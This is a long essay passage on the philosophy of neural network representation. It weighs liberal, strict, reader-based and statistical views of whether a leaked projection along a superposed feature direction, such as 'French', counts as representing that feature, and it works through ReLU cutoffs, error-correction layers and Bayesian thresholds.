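Dividing the total by 2 gives exactly the AND. When only French is on, the contract weight has no effect on the outputs, so sorting the neurons by its sign is like sorting them at random, and the two groups cancel. When both are on, neurons with two positive weights respond strongly and nothing cancels them. Without the ReLU, the neuron with two negative weights would output −2 and bring the total back to zero.

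Other active features add noise and also shrink the difference, so the readout has to account for how many features are on and average over many neurons. The required width still grows only as $1/\varepsilon^2$, where $\varepsilon$ is the largest error allowed, and as a power of the logarithm of the number of input features. With 10,000 input features there are 49,995,000 pairs, but for a given error the number of neurons needed grows far more slowly than the number of pairs.

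If every conjunction that can be read from a layer counted as represented, this untrained layer would represent "French and a contract", "about dogs and in Portuguese" and nearly 50 million others. When ten features are on, 45 of the conjunctions are true. On the liberal view, the layer would also slightly represent almost all the false ones, because their readouts are close to zero but rarely equal to it.

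This is a poor result for a theory of tokening. Nothing in the layer developed to detect French contracts, and no later component responds to them. Someone who already had the pair in mind built the readout by working out which neurons to add and which to subtract. Much of what makes the answer correct is therefore in the readout, since a different choice of signs would give a different pair from the same outputs.

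Hänni and colleagues argue instead that if random weights already make all these conjunctions available, training has a good starting point for using them, and real networks may well compute many logical combinations this way. Their argument is about what a network could easily learn to do, so it doesn't require the untrained layer to represent anything in the philosophical sense. "Linearly represented" is a technical term in their paper, and it can reasonably apply to random networks.

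The theorem also covers only pairs of on-off features, in very large numbers, so it doesn't show that every property of the input can be read from a random network. But the 50 million unintended conjunctions show that being accurately readable isn't enough for something to count as represented. A defender of the liberal view could require that training shaped the direction or that a later component reads it, but either condition goes beyond the size of the projection, and an absent feature's projection might not meet it.

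### The case for counting none

The strict view starts from an older dispute about whether neural networks could explain thought. Anyone who can think that Jack loves Jill can also think that Jill loves Jack. Philosophers call this systematicity. In 1988 Jerry Fodor and Zenon Pylyshyn argued that the best explanation is a language of thought, in which thoughts have parts, as sentences have words, and mental processes operate on those parts. On this account, anyone who can think the first thought already has the parts needed for the second.

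Paul Smolensky answered with a scheme for storing structured thoughts as sums of vectors. In *Connectionism and the Problem of Systematicity*, first published in 1990, Fodor and McLaughlin (1991) posed a dilemma for him. Either his networks can't explain systematicity, and so are inadequate as a theory of cognition, or they explain it through processes that respond to the parts of mental representations, and so are only a way of building a language of thought out of neurons.

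The scheme in Smolensky's *Tensor Product Variable Binding and the Representation of Symbolic Structures* (1990) assigns one vector to each thing, such as Jack, and another to each role, such as the one who loves. To put Jack in a role, it multiplies every entry of Jack's vector by every entry of the role's vector, which gives their tensor product. It then adds the tensor products for all the pairs of things and roles in the thought.

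A small example, leaving out the verb, shows what this does. Let Jack be (1, 2) and Jill be (2, −1), and let the role of lover be (1, 1) and the role of beloved be (1, −1). Then

$$\text{Jack} \otimes \text{lover} = (1, 1, 2, 2), \qquad \text{Jill} \otimes \text{beloved} = (2, -2, -1, 1),$$

and their sum, which stands for Jack loving Jill, is (3, −1, 1, 3). Exchanging the two people gives (3, 1, 1, −3), so the scheme distinguishes who loves whom. To find the lover in the first sum, take its entries two at a time, multiply each pair by the lover vector and divide by 2. The result is (1, 2), which is Jack.

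The sequence (1, 2) appears nowhere in (3, −1, 1, 3), however, whereas a written sentence contains its words. Fodor and McLaughlin's objection rests on this difference. Aydede's *Language of Thought* quotes their condition for one expression to be a classical constituent of another: "the first is tokened whenever the second is tokened". Nobody can write "Jack loves Jill" without writing "Jack", but a network can be in the state (3, −1, 1, 3) without being in the state for Jack. The same vector can also be written as infinitely many other sums, such as (3, 0, 0, 0) + (0, −1, 1, 3), whose parts need not stand for anything.

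If the Jack vector isn't there when the network is in the summed state, it can't cause anything, so no process can respond to it. The whole vector causes whatever happens next. Aydede reads this worry about causation as Fodor and McLaughlin's real objection.

### From sentences to superposed features

Fodor and McLaughlin's argument concerned sentence-like thoughts. If we extend it to superposed features, the activation vector $h$ would be one state, and the French component $x_i w_i$ would be only one of the terms into which we can divide it. No separate French state would occur, whether $x_i$ is 0.05 or 1. Leakage would then produce no false tokens, because nothing along the French direction would be a token.

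Superposition strengthens the argument in one respect. Smolensky's scheme recovers Jack exactly, provided its vectors don't exceed the network's capacity. Tetzlaff (2006), who defends the classical side in the dissertation *Bee-ing There*, notes that recovering the right parts depends on the role vectors being independent. When features outnumber dimensions, their directions can't all be independent, so even with a complete list of those directions, several mixtures may give the same vector, as with the dark red and the salmon. The French component is therefore less definite than the Jack component.

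The strict view has a serious limitation, though. A vector with no representational parts could still represent something complicated as a whole. On Tetzlaff's account of these networks, a pattern of activity can mean that Andy loves Betty without any part of it meaning Andy. The vector for a French contract could likewise mean, as a whole, that the text is a contract in French. We can then ask whether the content of the whole vector for the English contract includes French. The strict view doesn't answer this, because it only denies that the projection represents French.

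### Replies to the causal argument

Smolensky later replied, as Tetzlaff reports, by comparing the sum to a musical chord. The notes' sound waves combine into one complex wave, but the ear can still pick out each note. The notes seem to have their own effects even though only their sum reaches the ear.

Tetzlaff first considers a recording of the chord on magnetic tape. The tape holds a single magnetic pattern, and the patterns for the separate notes would have been on it only if someone had recorded the notes separately. Tetzlaff summarises Fodor and McLaughlin's rejoinder as "counterfactual causes cannot have actual effects". A machine can recover the notes from the tape, but this shows only that the pattern carries information about them. Tetzlaff allows that the notes of a live chord may be different, because separate waves could exist first and then combine, each contributing to the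 shape of the result.

If the French feature is active at 0.31, some earlier part of the network may have added a vector of that length along the French direction. On the English contract, the projection is the same, but it is leakage, and no part of the network added anything for French. Someone who counted components by their origin would therefore include the weak French signal and exclude the leakage, without any cutoff. But later parts of the network receive only the sum, so they can't respond to this difference.

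*Connectionism and the Problem of Systematicity (Continued)* (Fodor, 1997) says that Smolensky was by then claiming that vectors encode sentence-like trees whose structure explains compositional thought "acausally". Fodor compared this to a free lunch. He did not think the trees could explain anything if they had no causal role.

Chalmers (1993), in *Connectionism and compositionality*, tested the causal claim. He used a network to compress sentences such as "John loves Michael" and "Michael is loved by John" into patterns over 13 units. Five choices for each of the subject, verb and object gave 125 active sentences and 125 passive ones. He then trained a second network on 75 of the pairs to turn the pattern for an active sentence directly into the pattern for its passive counterpart. For the 50 active sentences he had held back, the output always decoded to the correct passive sentence,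 and the reverse task gave the same result.

The second network never extracted the names or the verb as a separate step. Chalmers concludes that a process can respond to the structure of a sentence even when the representation contains no explicit tokens of the parts, which Fodor and McLaughlin had denied. The perfect score on new sentences is evidence that the network had not memorised the pairs, although the sentences all had one simple form and a tiny vocabulary.

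The experiment is weaker evidence that individual components are causes, because a defender of the strict view could accept the result and attribute it to the whole pattern. Chalmers's patterns are also less like superposed features than Smolensky's are. Chalmers stresses that a concept can have different patterns in different contexts, whereas a superposed feature has the same direction on every input.

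Guarini (1996), in *Tensor Products and Split-Level Architecture*, takes a position between the two sides. He accepts that the parts of a tensor product have no tokens of their own and uses this to argue that Smolensky's networks don't merely implement a language of thought. But he rejects the complaint that a vector can be divided in too many ways, because which division matters depends on the system that uses the representation. The sentence "Jack loves Jill" can also be divided badly, for example into "Ja", "cklov" and "esJill". A classical system avoids this because it is built to be sensitive to the spaces between words, and a tensor product network is likewise built to recover things and roles.

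Two writers sympathetic to the language of thought also disagree with Fodor and McLaughlin on this point. Aydede argues that a system can have a language of thought without explicit tokens of the parts. He finds no real argument that such tokens are necessary, only the rhetorical question of how else a process could respond to structure. Lormand (1991), in *Connectionist Languages of Thought*, holds that complex symbols must literally have other symbols as parts. But he claims that Smolensky's models meet this requirement, so even someone on the classical side need not deny that the components are there.

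### What a ReLU adds

Guarini's point about construction becomes more definite when a single ReLU neuron reads the activation vector. Give the neuron input weights that match the French direction and a bias of −0.5, so that its output is

$$\text{ReLU}(w_{\text{French}} \cdot h - 0.5).$$

If French is the only active feature, at strength 1, the output is 0.5. Removing the French component reduces the output to zero. Changing $h$ at a right angle to the French direction doesn't affect the output, however large the change.

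Tetzlaff's answer to cases like this is that the network multiplies each entry of the vector by a connection weight and adds up the products, and that these steps involve single units, never a component such as French. This is true of the individual steps, but their total is the projection, and the neuron's response depends on that total. The projection was only one of many ways to describe $h$, but at the neuron it is the value of a real state that has effects, so the claim that it is imaginary no longer holds.

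The ReLU also helps determine which directions matter. In a purely linear network, one can rotate a layer's outputs and undo the rotation in the next layer's weights without changing what the network computes, so no particular set of directions is special. With a ReLU in between, the rotation usually changes the result, because rotating a vector and then setting its negative numbers to zero is different from doing the two in the opposite order. The neurons' input weights therefore single out certain projections, which an arbitrary decomposition of the vector would not.

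But the neuron's output depends on the projection, which includes leakage. Suppose the features form the pentagon, with arrows of length 1, and French is absent while both of its neighbours are active at 1. Each neighbour leaks 0.31 onto the French direction. Neither leak would be enough alone, but together they make 0.62, and this total causes the neuron to output 0.12. Someone could still say that the relevant cause is the fact that $h$ has a certain component. Tetzlaff considers and rejects this reply, and here it has the added problem that the neuron fires even though $h$ has no French component.

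The ReLU therefore undermines the strict view's causal argument without restoring the liberal view. On the English contract, only the contract feature is active, and the projection of 0.31 leaves this neuron's output at zero. A second neuron with the same weights and no bias would output 0.31, as it would for a text with French active at that strength.

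## The view that a feature is represented when a later component reads it

Given the English contract, the neuron with a bias of −0.5 outputs zero, as it would if the projection along the French direction were zero. On a third view, this settles whether the projection represents French, since it does so only if a later component of the network, the reader, takes it as input and behaves differently because of it. The reader's bias then sets the cutoff, so no researcher has to choose one.

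### Harding's three criteria

Harding (2023), in *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing*, proposes three criteria for when a network's activations represent a property of the input, such as whether a noun is singular or plural. The activations must carry information about the property, the network must use that information to perform its task, and it must be possible, at least in principle, for the activations to misrepresent the property on a particular input. The criteria come from the philosophy of cognitive science, and Harding offers them as building blocks for a theory of representation, not as a complete definition.

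A probe that predicts the property on new inputs is enough to show that the activation vector carries information about it, but testing whether the network uses that information requires an intervention. The researcher changes the vector so that it carries less information about the property, leaves the rest of the vector unchanged, and checks whether the network does its task worse. Nobody knows exactly how the later layers decode the property, so Harding requires the change to make every plausible probe's predictions less certain.

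These tests apply first to the whole pattern of activations across a task's inputs. Harding argues that a single activation vector carries no information by itself, because a message is informative only relative to a way of decoding it. A decoder that allows for leakage would treat the contract's 0.31 as evidence against French, while one that ignores leakage would treat it as a sign that French is weakly present. On the reader view, the network's own later components determine the decoding.

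Harding counts a representation as incorrect when it leads later layers to process the input as though it had a property it lacks. Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, describe a corresponding experiment. A researcher takes the relevant information from an input that has the property and copies it into the activations for an input that lacks it. If the network then predictably treats the second input as having the property, the activations can misrepresent whether an input has it. For the English contract, the researcher would add a full-strength French component and check whether the network starts to treat the text as French.

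*Representation in large language models* (2025) rejects the third criterion, arguing that misrepresentation alone doesn't explain anything, and *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (2024) finds it redundant for its own purposes. The criterion is harder to give up in the case of leakage, where part of the question is whether the contract's projection is an error or represents nothing.

### Content and consumers

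Philosophers call a component that takes in a state and acts on it the state's consumer. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (Landau and Keren, 2026) traces the idea that use helps determine content to theories that Ruth Millikan and others developed in the 1980s. According to these theories, a state represents what it has the function of indicating, or of helping the system respond to. It has this function because systems of that kind used it successfully in the past, so a state that guides how a system deals with horses still means *horse* when a zebra triggers it.

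A neural network has no evolutionary history, but Landau and Keren point out that Nicholas Shea's version of the theory also lets functions arise through learning from feedback. Training could then give the components that read the French direction their function. This makes it less odd that the choice of loss, which helps set the bias, also affects what the network represents. On a consumer theory we would expect this, just as we would expect an animal's evolutionary history to affect what its brain states represent.

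### Matching the network to a simpler model

Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025), in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, restate the three criteria in terms of causal models. Their main example is a task with two pairs of objects, say two shapes and two faces, where the pairs count as alike if both match or both differ. A simple model of the task has one variable for whether the shapes match, another for whether the faces match, and an output for whether the two variables agree.

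A network implements this model, roughly, if every change to a variable in the model has a corresponding change in the network with the same effects. The part of the network that corresponds to the second variable then represents whether the faces match. It carries that information, and forcing it to the wrong value produces a wrong answer. In a network trained on this task, the researchers found no group of neurons that corresponded directly to the variables, but they did find a correspondence after rotating the activation space. The variables lay along directions that didn't line up with individual neurons.

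To apply this to the contract, suppose a model has a French variable that is either on or off, and we need a rule for which projections count as on. Projections of 0.05 and 0.31 both have no effect through the neuron with a bias of −0.5, so the rule can count both as off and still describe what that neuron does accurately. Removing the 0.31 projection changes nothing, so that projection fails the test for use and does not count as a token of any representation.

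Later layers can also use a zero. If they produce English words whenever the French neuron outputs zero, that zero serves as a sign that the text is not in French. A defender of the reader view could therefore say that the weak projection represents *not French*, or that it represents nothing. Either way, it doesn't represent French to degree 0.31, since a projection of 0.05 would have had the same effect.

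An on-off variable fits less well above the cutoff. A projection of 0.6 makes the neuron output 0.1, while a projection of 1 makes it output 0.5. Counting both as on leaves out a difference that later layers may respond to. The variable fits exactly only if something in the network removes this difference.

### Layers that restore clean values

This is useful when a network computes in superposition over many layers. Suppose a network computes the AND of two features with a neuron that outputs $\text{ReLU}(x_1 + x_2 - 1)$. If each input is off by up to 0.01, the output can be off by 0.02. If the next layer takes the AND of two such outputs, the error can reach 0.04, and after six layers it can reach 0.64. By then, a value that should be 0 can be larger than one that should be 1, even without the new leakage that each layer adds.

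A later layer can't always compute with a feature just because a line separates the inputs that have it from those that don't. Hänni and colleagues show that if two features are separable but the gap between present and absent is tiny, another layer of neurons may be unable to make even their AND separable. The features can be combined when their readouts are close to 0 for absent and 1 for present. A deep network therefore has to keep this gap large enough as it computes.

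Hänni and colleagues do this by adding error-correction layers. With these layers, a network of width $d$ can carry out logical circuits about $d^{1.5}$ features wide, ignoring logarithmic factors, and the number of steps can grow as any power of $d$. The circuits must be sparse, with few features on at each step. A staircase function, flat outside the interval from 1/3 to 2/3, shows how correction works for one feature:

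$$s(x) = 3\,\text{ReLU}(x - \tfrac{1}{3}) - 3\,\text{ReLU}(x - \tfrac{2}{3}).$$

The function outputs exactly 0 for any value up to 1/3 and exactly 1 for any value from 2/3 upwards. In between, the output rises in a straight line. As long as the errors stay below 1/3, the function removes them, and the next layer receives exactly 0 or 1.

Adler and Shavit (2024), in *On the Complexity of Neural Computation in Superposition*, also treat accumulating error as the obstacle to depth. It had confined an earlier construction to a single layer, whereas theirs eliminates the error, so that layers can follow one another to any depth. A cutoff at 1/2, applied in two steps, can do this kind of cleaning:

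$$y = \text{ReLU}(x - \tfrac{1}{2}), \qquad z = 1 - \text{ReLU}(1 - 4y).$$

The first step sets every value of 1/2 or less to 0. The second sets every value that was originally at least 3/4 to 1. A leak of 0.31 therefore becomes 0, and a French feature that interference has reduced to 0.9 becomes 1. A single ReLU with a bias of −0.5 would have turned the 0.9 into 0.4 and passed the error to the next layer.

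This mechanism gives the reader view its best support. A later component that receives only the cleaned value cannot respond to the difference between 0.31 and 0, or between 0.9 and 1, so the on-off model of French is exact for all values outside the narrow middle range. The cutoff also has a clear purpose, because without it the computation would break down after a few layers. In the toy models, the bias traded some errors against others to lower the average error.

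Adler and Shavit also prove that $d$ neurons can compute at most about $d^2/\log d$ features for the kinds of problem they study, although the number of features a layer can store may grow exponentially with its number of neurons. Their proof is a counting argument. A network that can compute any chosen list of ANDs must encode the choice in its parameters, and a longer list takes more bits. With 1,000 neurons and about a million weights per layer, the limit is on the order of 100,000 features, ignoring constant factors. This fits the reader view's distinction between having a direction for French and being able to use it.

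However, a layer with more features than neurons can't give every feature its own pair of ReLUs, so its neurons have to handle mixtures of features, and no single neuron sets the threshold for French. Rounding also suits only features that are on or off, since it would turn a mildly positive review with a sentiment of 0.2 into a neutral one. These networks are also mathematical constructions. Adler and Shavit report that later work found one of their techniques, routing inputs through shared channels, in small trained networks, but this isn't evidence that trained networks round their values.

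### One projection, several readers

If the reader's bias sets the cutoff, two readers with different biases can disagree about the same projection. Suppose that one neuron detects French as before, with a bias of −0.5, and another detects French contracts by adding the French and contract projections and subtracting 1. On the English contract, the first neuron receives 0.31 and outputs zero. The second receives 0.31 from French and 1 from contract, so it outputs

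$$\text{ReLU}(0.31 + 1 - 1) = 0.31 .$$

The same leak clearly affects one reader but not the other. The second neuron has no fixed cutoff for French, because the projection it needs depends on how strongly the contract feature is active.

A feature can also be fully active and have no effect on a layer. In Hänni and colleagues' construction for computing ANDs, each neuron receives a small random group of on-off inputs, adds them up and subtracts 1. If French is the only feature on, every neuron that receives it computes 1 − 1 and outputs zero, and the other neurons output zero too. Removing French would therefore not change the layer's output. Applied strictly, the reader view implies that French at full strength represents nothing for this layer on this occasion. That seems wrong, since French has no effect here only because no other feature is on to combine with it.

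One reply is to make content relative to a reader. *Use and usability* (Baker, Lange and colleagues, 2026) compares how philosophers, neuroscientists and computer scientists talk about representation. It gives the example of an encrypted file, which could be said to represent its original contents only for someone with the key. Similarly, the retina might represent which objects are in view for the person whose brain can decode its signals, but not for an eavesdropper with less computing power. On this view, the contract's projection would represent French for the neuron that detects French contracts but not for the neuron that detects French, without contradiction.

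A problem with this reply is that thousands of neurons in a language model may read the same activation vector, so there may be no single answer to whether the network represents the text as French. *Representation in large language models* objects that Harding's criteria make representation relative to a task, so claims about it become less general and explain less. Making representation relative to individual readers as well would narrow those claims further. We could restore a single answer by saying that the network represents French if at least one reader responds, but then the most sensitive reader would set the cutoff for the whole network.

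### Readers without a cutoff

Some readers have no threshold and respond to every projection, however small. A language model's output matrix, for instance, uses only dot products to turn the final activation vector into a score for each possible next word or word piece. If a full-strength French feature raises the score of "le" relative to "the" by 5, a leak of 0.31 raises it by 1.55. The model turns scores into probabilities by exponentiating them, so the leak multiplies the odds of "le" against "the" by about 4.7. That could matter if the two words had similar scores, but would hardly matter if the odds were a million to one.

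For such a component, the reader view is very close to the liberal view, because every nonzero projection makes some difference. A defender of the reader view could count only differences that change which word gets the highest score. This would bring back a cutoff, but the cutoff would depend on all the other scores, so the same French projection could count in one sentence but not in another.

Even a neuron needn't have a sharp cutoff. Many language models replace the ReLU with a smoother function called the GELU, which gives small negative outputs for negative inputs instead of setting them to zero. With a bias of −0.5, projections of 0.05 and 0.31 produce outputs of about −0.15 and −0.08, so they remain different. Experiments are needed to determine how much such small differences matter in trained networks.

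### Whose cutoff is it?

In the toy model, the ReLU comes after the activation vector, so changing the reader's bias changes the output without changing the vector for the English contract. It seems strange that a change elsewhere in the network could determine whether this vector represents French.

We could avoid this by taking the reader's output as the vehicle of representation. The output is zero on the contract, and it has a built-in cutoff. But then nothing represents French until the reader has produced its output, and the overlapping directions in the activation vector only store what is used later to form a representation. This would be an awkward result for a view meant to explain how superposed vectors represent things.

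A better answer is Shea's suggestion, discussed by Geiger and colleagues, that a vehicle could be a set of points in the space of possible activations. The vehicle for French would be the region of activation vectors whose projection exceeds 0.5, and the contract's vector lies outside it. The component that reads the feature sets the boundary, but whether a given vector falls inside is a fact about that vector. Similarly, whether a piece of metal is the key to a door depends on the lock, but the shape that makes it fit is a property of the metal.

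### When a leak gets through

When both of French's neighbours in the pentagon are active, their combined leak of 0.62 makes the French neuron output 0.12 even though French is absent. A later component has read the projection and responded to it, so the reader view implies that the network mistakenly represents the text as French.

The verdict fits Harding's account of incorrect representation if later layers use the 0.12 as a sign of French. It also means that misrepresentation may be common. In the pentagon with the lowest average error, a leak gets past the bias about a third of the time when a neighbour is active, so the filter that training favours regularly misrepresents its inputs.

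That isn't an objection in itself, since, as Baker and colleagues observe, an animal may do well to represent a predator too often because fleeing from nothing does much less harm than failing to flee. A more serious difficulty is how to justify calling the leak an error. The neuron reliably responds to French and to texts with both neighbours. A model with the variable "French, or both neighbours" would match the network perfectly, and on that model the neuron has made no mistake. This is the disjunction problem again, and Geiger and colleagues recognise a version of it. On their account, misrepresentation is possible only if we sometimes prefer a simpler model that fits the network less exactly. They suggest that we may have good reason to, for example because the simpler model better predicts what the network will do on new inputs, or because the larger system treats the deviation as an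 error and tends to correct it.

Harding's test for use has a related problem. Removing the leak of 0.62 improves the network's performance on that text, so when tested on this input alone, the network doesn't count as using the information. The test gives the expected result only across many inputs, most of which have a high French projection because they are in French.

### Requiring systematic use

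This suggests a second reply, which is to require that the network use the direction systematically. One effect on one reader would not be enough, because the direction would have to lead the network to treat texts as French across a wide range of cases, including contracts, recipes and kinds of text it had not met in training. Geiger and colleagues call this kind of restriction sensible when we want to predict behaviour on new inputs. In their example, a child who can compare pairs of shapes and faces but fails when the faces are replaced by arrows has shown only that she represents sameness within some limited domain.

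Requiring systematic use gives the right result for the AND layer. French has no effect when it is the only feature on, but it makes the right difference whenever the text is also a contract or about dogs, so the layer uses it. The requirement also keeps a stray response to a leak from giving the direction a new meaning. But content can still be hard to determine. Baker and colleagues note that researchers have known for decades that part of a frog's brain responds to moving dark spots and helps the frog catch prey, but they still debate what it represents.

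Once systematic use has fixed what the French direction means, we still need a rule for which projections along it count as tokens. A natural one is to count a projection if it falls in the range where later components treat the text as French. If a layer cleans up the values with a staircase function, this range includes everything from 2/3 upwards, so the contract's projection of 0.31 falls outside it. If all the readers use the cleaned values, they also have the same cutoff, whatever their own biases. The rule picks out no such range for a linear reader, because halving the projection halves its effect. Even the staircase leaves a gap in the middle, where a projection of 0.5 comes out as 0.5 and the layer doesn't determine whether French is on or off.

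## The view that a feature is represented when it stands out from the noise

On the statistical view, a projection onto the French direction represents French when it is larger than leakage alone would plausibly produce. The projections might therefore provide a cutoff even when a later layer, responding smoothly to all of them, does not. If leakage along the French direction almost never exceeds 0.5, and French texts almost never score below 0.5, then 0.5 is a natural boundary regardless of what later layers do.

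On this view, whether a projection of 0.31 counts as representing a feature depends on how noisy the layer is. Suppose that 10,000 features have random directions in 1,000 dimensions, and that 20 of them are active at strength 1. By the variance formula from the toy models, the leakage has a standard deviation of $\sqrt{20/1000}$, or 0.141. On a typical input, about 140 absent features have a projection of 0.31 or more, so 0.31 doesn't stand out. A projection of 0.9 does, because only about one in ten billion absent features would reach it.

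### Two definitions of linear representation

For features that are either on or off, Hänni and colleagues distinguish a weak and a strong sense in which a layer can represent a feature linearly. In the weak sense, there is some readout vector $r$ that gives every input with the feature a higher score than every input without it:

$$r \cdot h(\text{without}) < r \cdot h(\text{with}).$$

Geometrically, a flat boundary separates the two groups of activation vectors. In the strong sense, the score must also be close to the right answer on every input,

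$$|r \cdot h - f| < \varepsilon,$$

where $f$ is 1 if the feature is present and 0 if it is absent. The readout may also add a constant to the score.

Every input without the feature scores below $\varepsilon$, and every input with it scores above $1 - \varepsilon$. If $\varepsilon$ is below 1/2, a cutoff at 1/2 therefore makes no mistakes. With $\varepsilon = 0.1$, we could put the cutoff anywhere from 0.1 to 0.9 without misclassifying any input. With $\varepsilon = 0.6$, a score of 0.5 could come from either kind of input.

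But we can get an error just below 1/2 for any feature that a flat boundary separates, however narrowly. We shrink all the feature's scores towards a point in the gap and place that point at 1/2. Scores are then slightly above 1/2 when the feature is present and slightly below when it is absent, so every error is less than 1/2. The strong sense requires an error well below 1/2, and therefore a gap that is wide compared with the spread of scores on each side.

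In the pentagon, the size of the error depends on how the projection is scaled. With one feature active at 1, the projection along the French direction is sometimes −0.81 when French is absent, an error of 0.81. Multiplying the projection by 0.55 and adding 0.14 brings every score within about 0.31 of the correct value. A cutoff of 0.5 detects French in the same cases whether it is applied to the original projection or to the new score.

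Both definitions concern a layer's behaviour over many inputs, so by themselves they only establish whether the layer has a usable direction for French. The statistical view adds that the network represents a particular text as French when the text's score falls on the French side of the boundary. On this view the network can misrepresent a text, since unusual leakage can push an English text's score over the boundary.

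### When there is room for a cutoff

Features that vary in strength need a more general condition. Vompa (2026), in *High-Probability Guarantees for Linear Accessibility in Feature Superposition*, gives one for a single input. Let $\varepsilon_{\text{absent}}$ be the largest leakage along the direction of any absent feature, $x_{\min}$ the strength of the weakest active feature, and $\varepsilon_{\text{active}}$ the largest error in an active feature's projection. A cutoff $\tau$ is certain to separate the active features from the absent ones if

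$$\varepsilon_{\text{absent}} < \tau < x_{\min} - \varepsilon_{\text{active}}.$$

A safe cutoff $\tau$ therefore exists only if the leakage on absent features is smaller than the weakest true strength minus its own error. In the pentagon, the contract feature leaks 0.31 onto French, so this requires French to always be stronger than 0.31 when it is present.

In the layer with 1,000 dimensions, the largest positive leak among the 9,980 absent features is typically about 0.54, and the smallest projection among the 20 active features is typically about 0.75. A cutoff between those values can usually separate the active features from the absent ones, but 0.5 is too low.

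Vompa also calculates how wide a layer has to be to keep leakage within a chosen tolerance $\varepsilon$. If the directions are random, the probability that leakage onto a given feature reaches $\varepsilon$ in size is at most $2\exp(-d\varepsilon^2/2k)$. Multiplying by $n$ gives a limit on the probability that this happens to any feature at all. If we want that probability to be at most $\delta$, it is enough to have

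$$d \geq \frac{2k}{\varepsilon^2}\,\ln\frac{2n}{\delta}.$$

This form assumes that leakage is the only noise, while Vompa's full version reserves part of the tolerance for noise from other sources. The required width grows in proportion to the number of active features but only with the logarithm of the total number, so adding features to the layer requires little extra width as long as few are active together.

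For 20 active features out of 10,000, a tolerance of 0.5 and a 1% chance of failure, the formula gives about 2,300 dimensions, which is enough but may be more than necessary. Vompa compared a normal approximation for the leakage with simulations of 40,000 trials per setting. The predicted and observed failure rates were close when failures were rare.

### Almost every input or every input

Vompa's guarantee applies to a set of active features chosen independently of the directions, and it allows a small chance of failure. A guarantee for every possible set of $k$ active features requires about $k^2 \log n$ dimensions. Vompa cites a proof by Garg, Kleinberg and Peng that no linear decoder can do much better.

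The difference comes from cancellation between positive and negative overlaps, which usually keeps the leakage near 0.14. But among the 9,999 other features, the 20 that overlap most with French do so by about 0.10 each. If exactly those 20 were active, the leakage onto French would be about 2, twice the projection of French alone at full strength. A random input would almost never activate that set, but a guarantee for every input has to cover it.

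Ivanitskiy and colleagues find the same contrast in the toy model with output $\text{ReLU}(W^{T}Wx + b)$, when each feature is either on or off. For random inputs and evenly spread directions with small overlaps, the nonzero outputs match the active features with high probability as long as $k$ is well below $d/\log n$. Their bias subtracts half a full-strength signal plus the average leakage, which puts the cutoff halfway between the average scores of absent and present features. If the directions have length 1 and sum to zero, the bias is $-\tfrac12 + k/n$, or −0.498 in the example with 20 active features.

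They give a test, computed from the overlaps, for whether a bias is guaranteed to work on every input. For each feature, the test adds the $k$ largest positive overlaps to the sizes of the $k-1$ largest negative ones. A suitable bias exists exactly when, for every feature, this total is smaller than the squared length of the feature's column.

One of the paper's examples has 50 features in 25 dimensions, with every overlap equal to 1/7 or −1/7. Three active features can leak at most 3/7 onto an absent one, while an active feature keeps at least 5/7 even if the other two both reduce its activation. With four active features, the leakage can reach 4/7 and an active feature can fall to 4/7, so no cutoff works for every input. Yet the paper also shows an input with six active features where a cutoff of 6/7 perfectly separates active features from absent ones.

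The statistical view has to count a feature as standing out when leakage is an improbable explanation for its projection, even if it is a possible one. Leakage in the 1,000-dimensional layer could reach 2, so requiring that leakage be impossible as an explanation would exclude even a full-strength French feature. Whether a feature is represented then depends on which features tend to be active together as well as on the vector itself. A defender can take the relevant probabilities from the network's training data, much as consumer theories take functions from past use. But the guarantees for random inputs also assume favourable directions, and Vompa acknowledges that the directions in language models needn't be spread uniformly at random.

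### Where to put the cutoff

Suppose we observe a projection $p$ in the layer with 1,000 dimensions and want to know whether French is active. Twenty of the 10,000 features are active on each input, so French has a prior probability of 0.002, or odds of 499 to 1 against.

As in the earlier calculation with Bayes' rule, a projection of 0.5 leaves the odds unchanged, because it is as far from 0 as it is from 1. For French to be more likely than not, the projection must satisfy

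$$\exp\!\left(\frac{2p-1}{2\sigma^2}\right) > 499, \qquad \sigma^2 = 0.02.$$

This requires $p$ to be above about 0.62. The probability of French is 23% at a projection of 0.6 and 98% at 0.7. The calculation uses the same $\sigma$ for both cases, although a present feature receives leakage from 19 other features instead of 20.

The value 0.62 minimises the expected number of mistakes, but mistakes may not be equally bad. If a false alarm costs $C_{\text{false}}$, a miss costs $C_{\text{miss}}$ and the prior is $\pi$, the cutoff with the lowest expected cost is

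$$\tau = \frac12 + \sigma^2 \ln\!\left(\frac{1-\pi}{\pi}\cdot\frac{C_{\text{false}}}{C_{\text{miss}}}\right).$$

If a miss is ten times as bad as a false alarm, the cutoff falls to about 0.58. The table shows the average number of mistakes per input across all 10,000 features.

| Relative costs | Best cutoff | False alarms per input | Misses per input |
|---|---|---|---|
| A miss costs 499 times as much | 0.50 | 2.0 | 0.004 |
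| A miss costs ten times as much | 0.58 | 0.22 | 0.03 |
| Both cost the same | 0.62 | 0.05 | 0.08 |
| A false alarm costs ten times as much | 0.67 | 0.01 | 0.20 |

For such rare features, the midpoint of 0.5 is the best cutoff only if a miss is hundreds of times worse than a false alarm. If the two errors are equally bad, the best cutoff is about 0.54 for a feature active on one input in ten and about 0.78 for a feature active on one in a million. A projection of 0.6 would then count as representing the first feature but not the second.

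The disagreement shrinks as the layer gets wider. In 2,000 dimensions, the cutoff is 0.56 if both kinds of error count as equally bad. More importantly, very few borderline cases remain. With 1,000 dimensions, about two absent features per input have a projection above 0.5, but with 2,000 this happens on only about one input in 350, so nearly any sensible cutoff gives the same verdicts. A defender of the statistical view can therefore accept that the exact cutoff is somewhat arbitrary and still hold that most verdicts are not. This defence is weaker for narrow layers and for features that are present but only weakly active.

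### A cutoff from the noise alone

We could try to avoid priors and costs by looking only at what leakage produces. In *The Pivotal Information Criterion*, Sardy, van Cutsem and van de Geer (2026) take this approach to the general statistical problem of choosing which of many candidate variables belong in a model. They set the penalty for including variables so that, if the data were pure noise, the procedure would select nothing with probability $1 - \alpha$, where $\alpha$ is a small probability chosen in advance. They conjecture that a lower penalty would produce many false discoveries and a higher one would needlessly miss real effects, and their simulations support this.

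Applied to leakage, the method sets the cutoff so that leakage has probability $\alpha$ of reaching it in at least one of the 10,000 features. The cutoff is about 0.67 for $\alpha = 1\%$, 0.62 for $\alpha = 5\%$, and 0.54 for $\alpha = 50\%$. The 5% cutoff happens to match the Bayesian cutoff for the case where both kinds of error are equally bad. Here we choose $\alpha$ instead of weighing the two errors, and that choice determines how many false alarms we accept.

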